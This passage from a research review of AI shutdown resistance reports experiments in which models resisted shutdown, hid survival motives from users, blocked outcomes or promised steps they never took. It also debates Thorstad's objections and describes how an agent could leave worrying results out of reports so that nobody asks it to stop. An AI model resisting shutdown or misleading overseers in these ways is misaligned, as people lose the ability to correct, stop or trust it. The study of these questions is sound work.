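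Models did not always tell people about these motives. Zhang and colleagues had the private reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for 79 episodes in which it resisted. In 35 of them, the reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival, but the model told the person so in only 17. Even private reasoning doesn't prove what a model wants, since the model may be playing the part of a threatened machine. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly treats a small model's choice of "keep" over "stop" as avoidance within the test, but not as proof of a motive.

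The overall figure of 26.4% also depends on a broad definition. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which is often sensible. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, three of the newest models in the study, had the lowest rates.

In *SurvAIval*, where the person left the choice to the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-protection, 64%, and it blocked the outcome in nearly nine in ten of those cases. The same model almost always stopped in *ShutdownMod*, where it was ordered to. Training a model to obey orders may therefore do little to change what it does when nobody gives one. The models also need different adjustments. Qwen needs to stop more often when the request is genuine, while Gemini needs to become harder to stop with a forged request and less inclined to protect itself when the choice is its own.

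### Thorstad's case that the difficulty is unproven

Thorstad denies that experiments like those of Schlatter and colleagues show a need for special shutdown designs. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite explicit instructions came from Grok 4. Thorstad is concerned with agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he argues that neither the experiments nor the theorems show that such agents would be hard to stop.

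Thorstad objects to Thornley's first theorem by distinguishing what an agent prefers from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop, and a request can change that agent's choice.

An urgent request to stop changes what the agent believes, as in the off-switch game. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. After the request, it believes that carrying on has a 2% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. Carrying on is now worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so the agent prefers to stop. Carrying on would also defy someone's wishes, which a considerate agent would mind.

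Thorstad also disputes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár (2023) about situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. Some of these functions make shutdown the best choice in the new situation. If the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to, shutdown is no longer the best choice for a patient enough agent. With nine such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that don't, so the chance that the agent accepts shutdown is at most one in ten. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, which he challenges with his example of the albino snake.

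The later *ShutdownMod* and *SurvAIval* cover many more tasks, which partly answers his complaint about thin evidence. Their results also complicate his prediction that models will honour urgent, well-explained requests. The production emergency was the most urgent request in *ShutdownMod*, yet models failed to comply with it 6.1% of the time on Terminal-Bench, nearly the highest rate for any request. In 71% of those cases, the model said the request looked suspicious. Non-compliance was only 1.1% for a calm notice that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. Urgency alone may not convince a model that catastrophe is near, because forgers write urgent messages too.

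The best reply to Thorstad is that an agent that obeys shutdown requests may still try to prevent them, which his own version of the problem requires it not to do. An agent that learns from requests has a reason to welcome them, because they warn it of disasters. But an agent that stops only out of respect for orders, while still expecting 10 from carrying on, does better if the order never comes. It could make a request less likely by leaving a worrying result out of a report, and it would gain as much from this as an agent with no respect for orders gained from locking the control-room door.

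Thorstad could answer that a considerate agent would also respect people's wish to be kept informed. That requires much more of the agent than dropping something when told to, and it assumes that training has made the agent considerate. Designs such as POST are meant for cases where it hasn't. Thorstad accepts that the difficulty would return if agents cared little about human preferences or badly misunderstood them, but says nobody has yet shown that they will.

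There is little evidence either way on whether agents try to keep people from asking them to stop. In 35% of the episodes in which Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step the person needed but never did, which could keep the person from asking again. The tests of DReST-trained models told the models how they could influence shutdown, and *ShutdownMod* inserts the request regardless of what the agent has done. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant.
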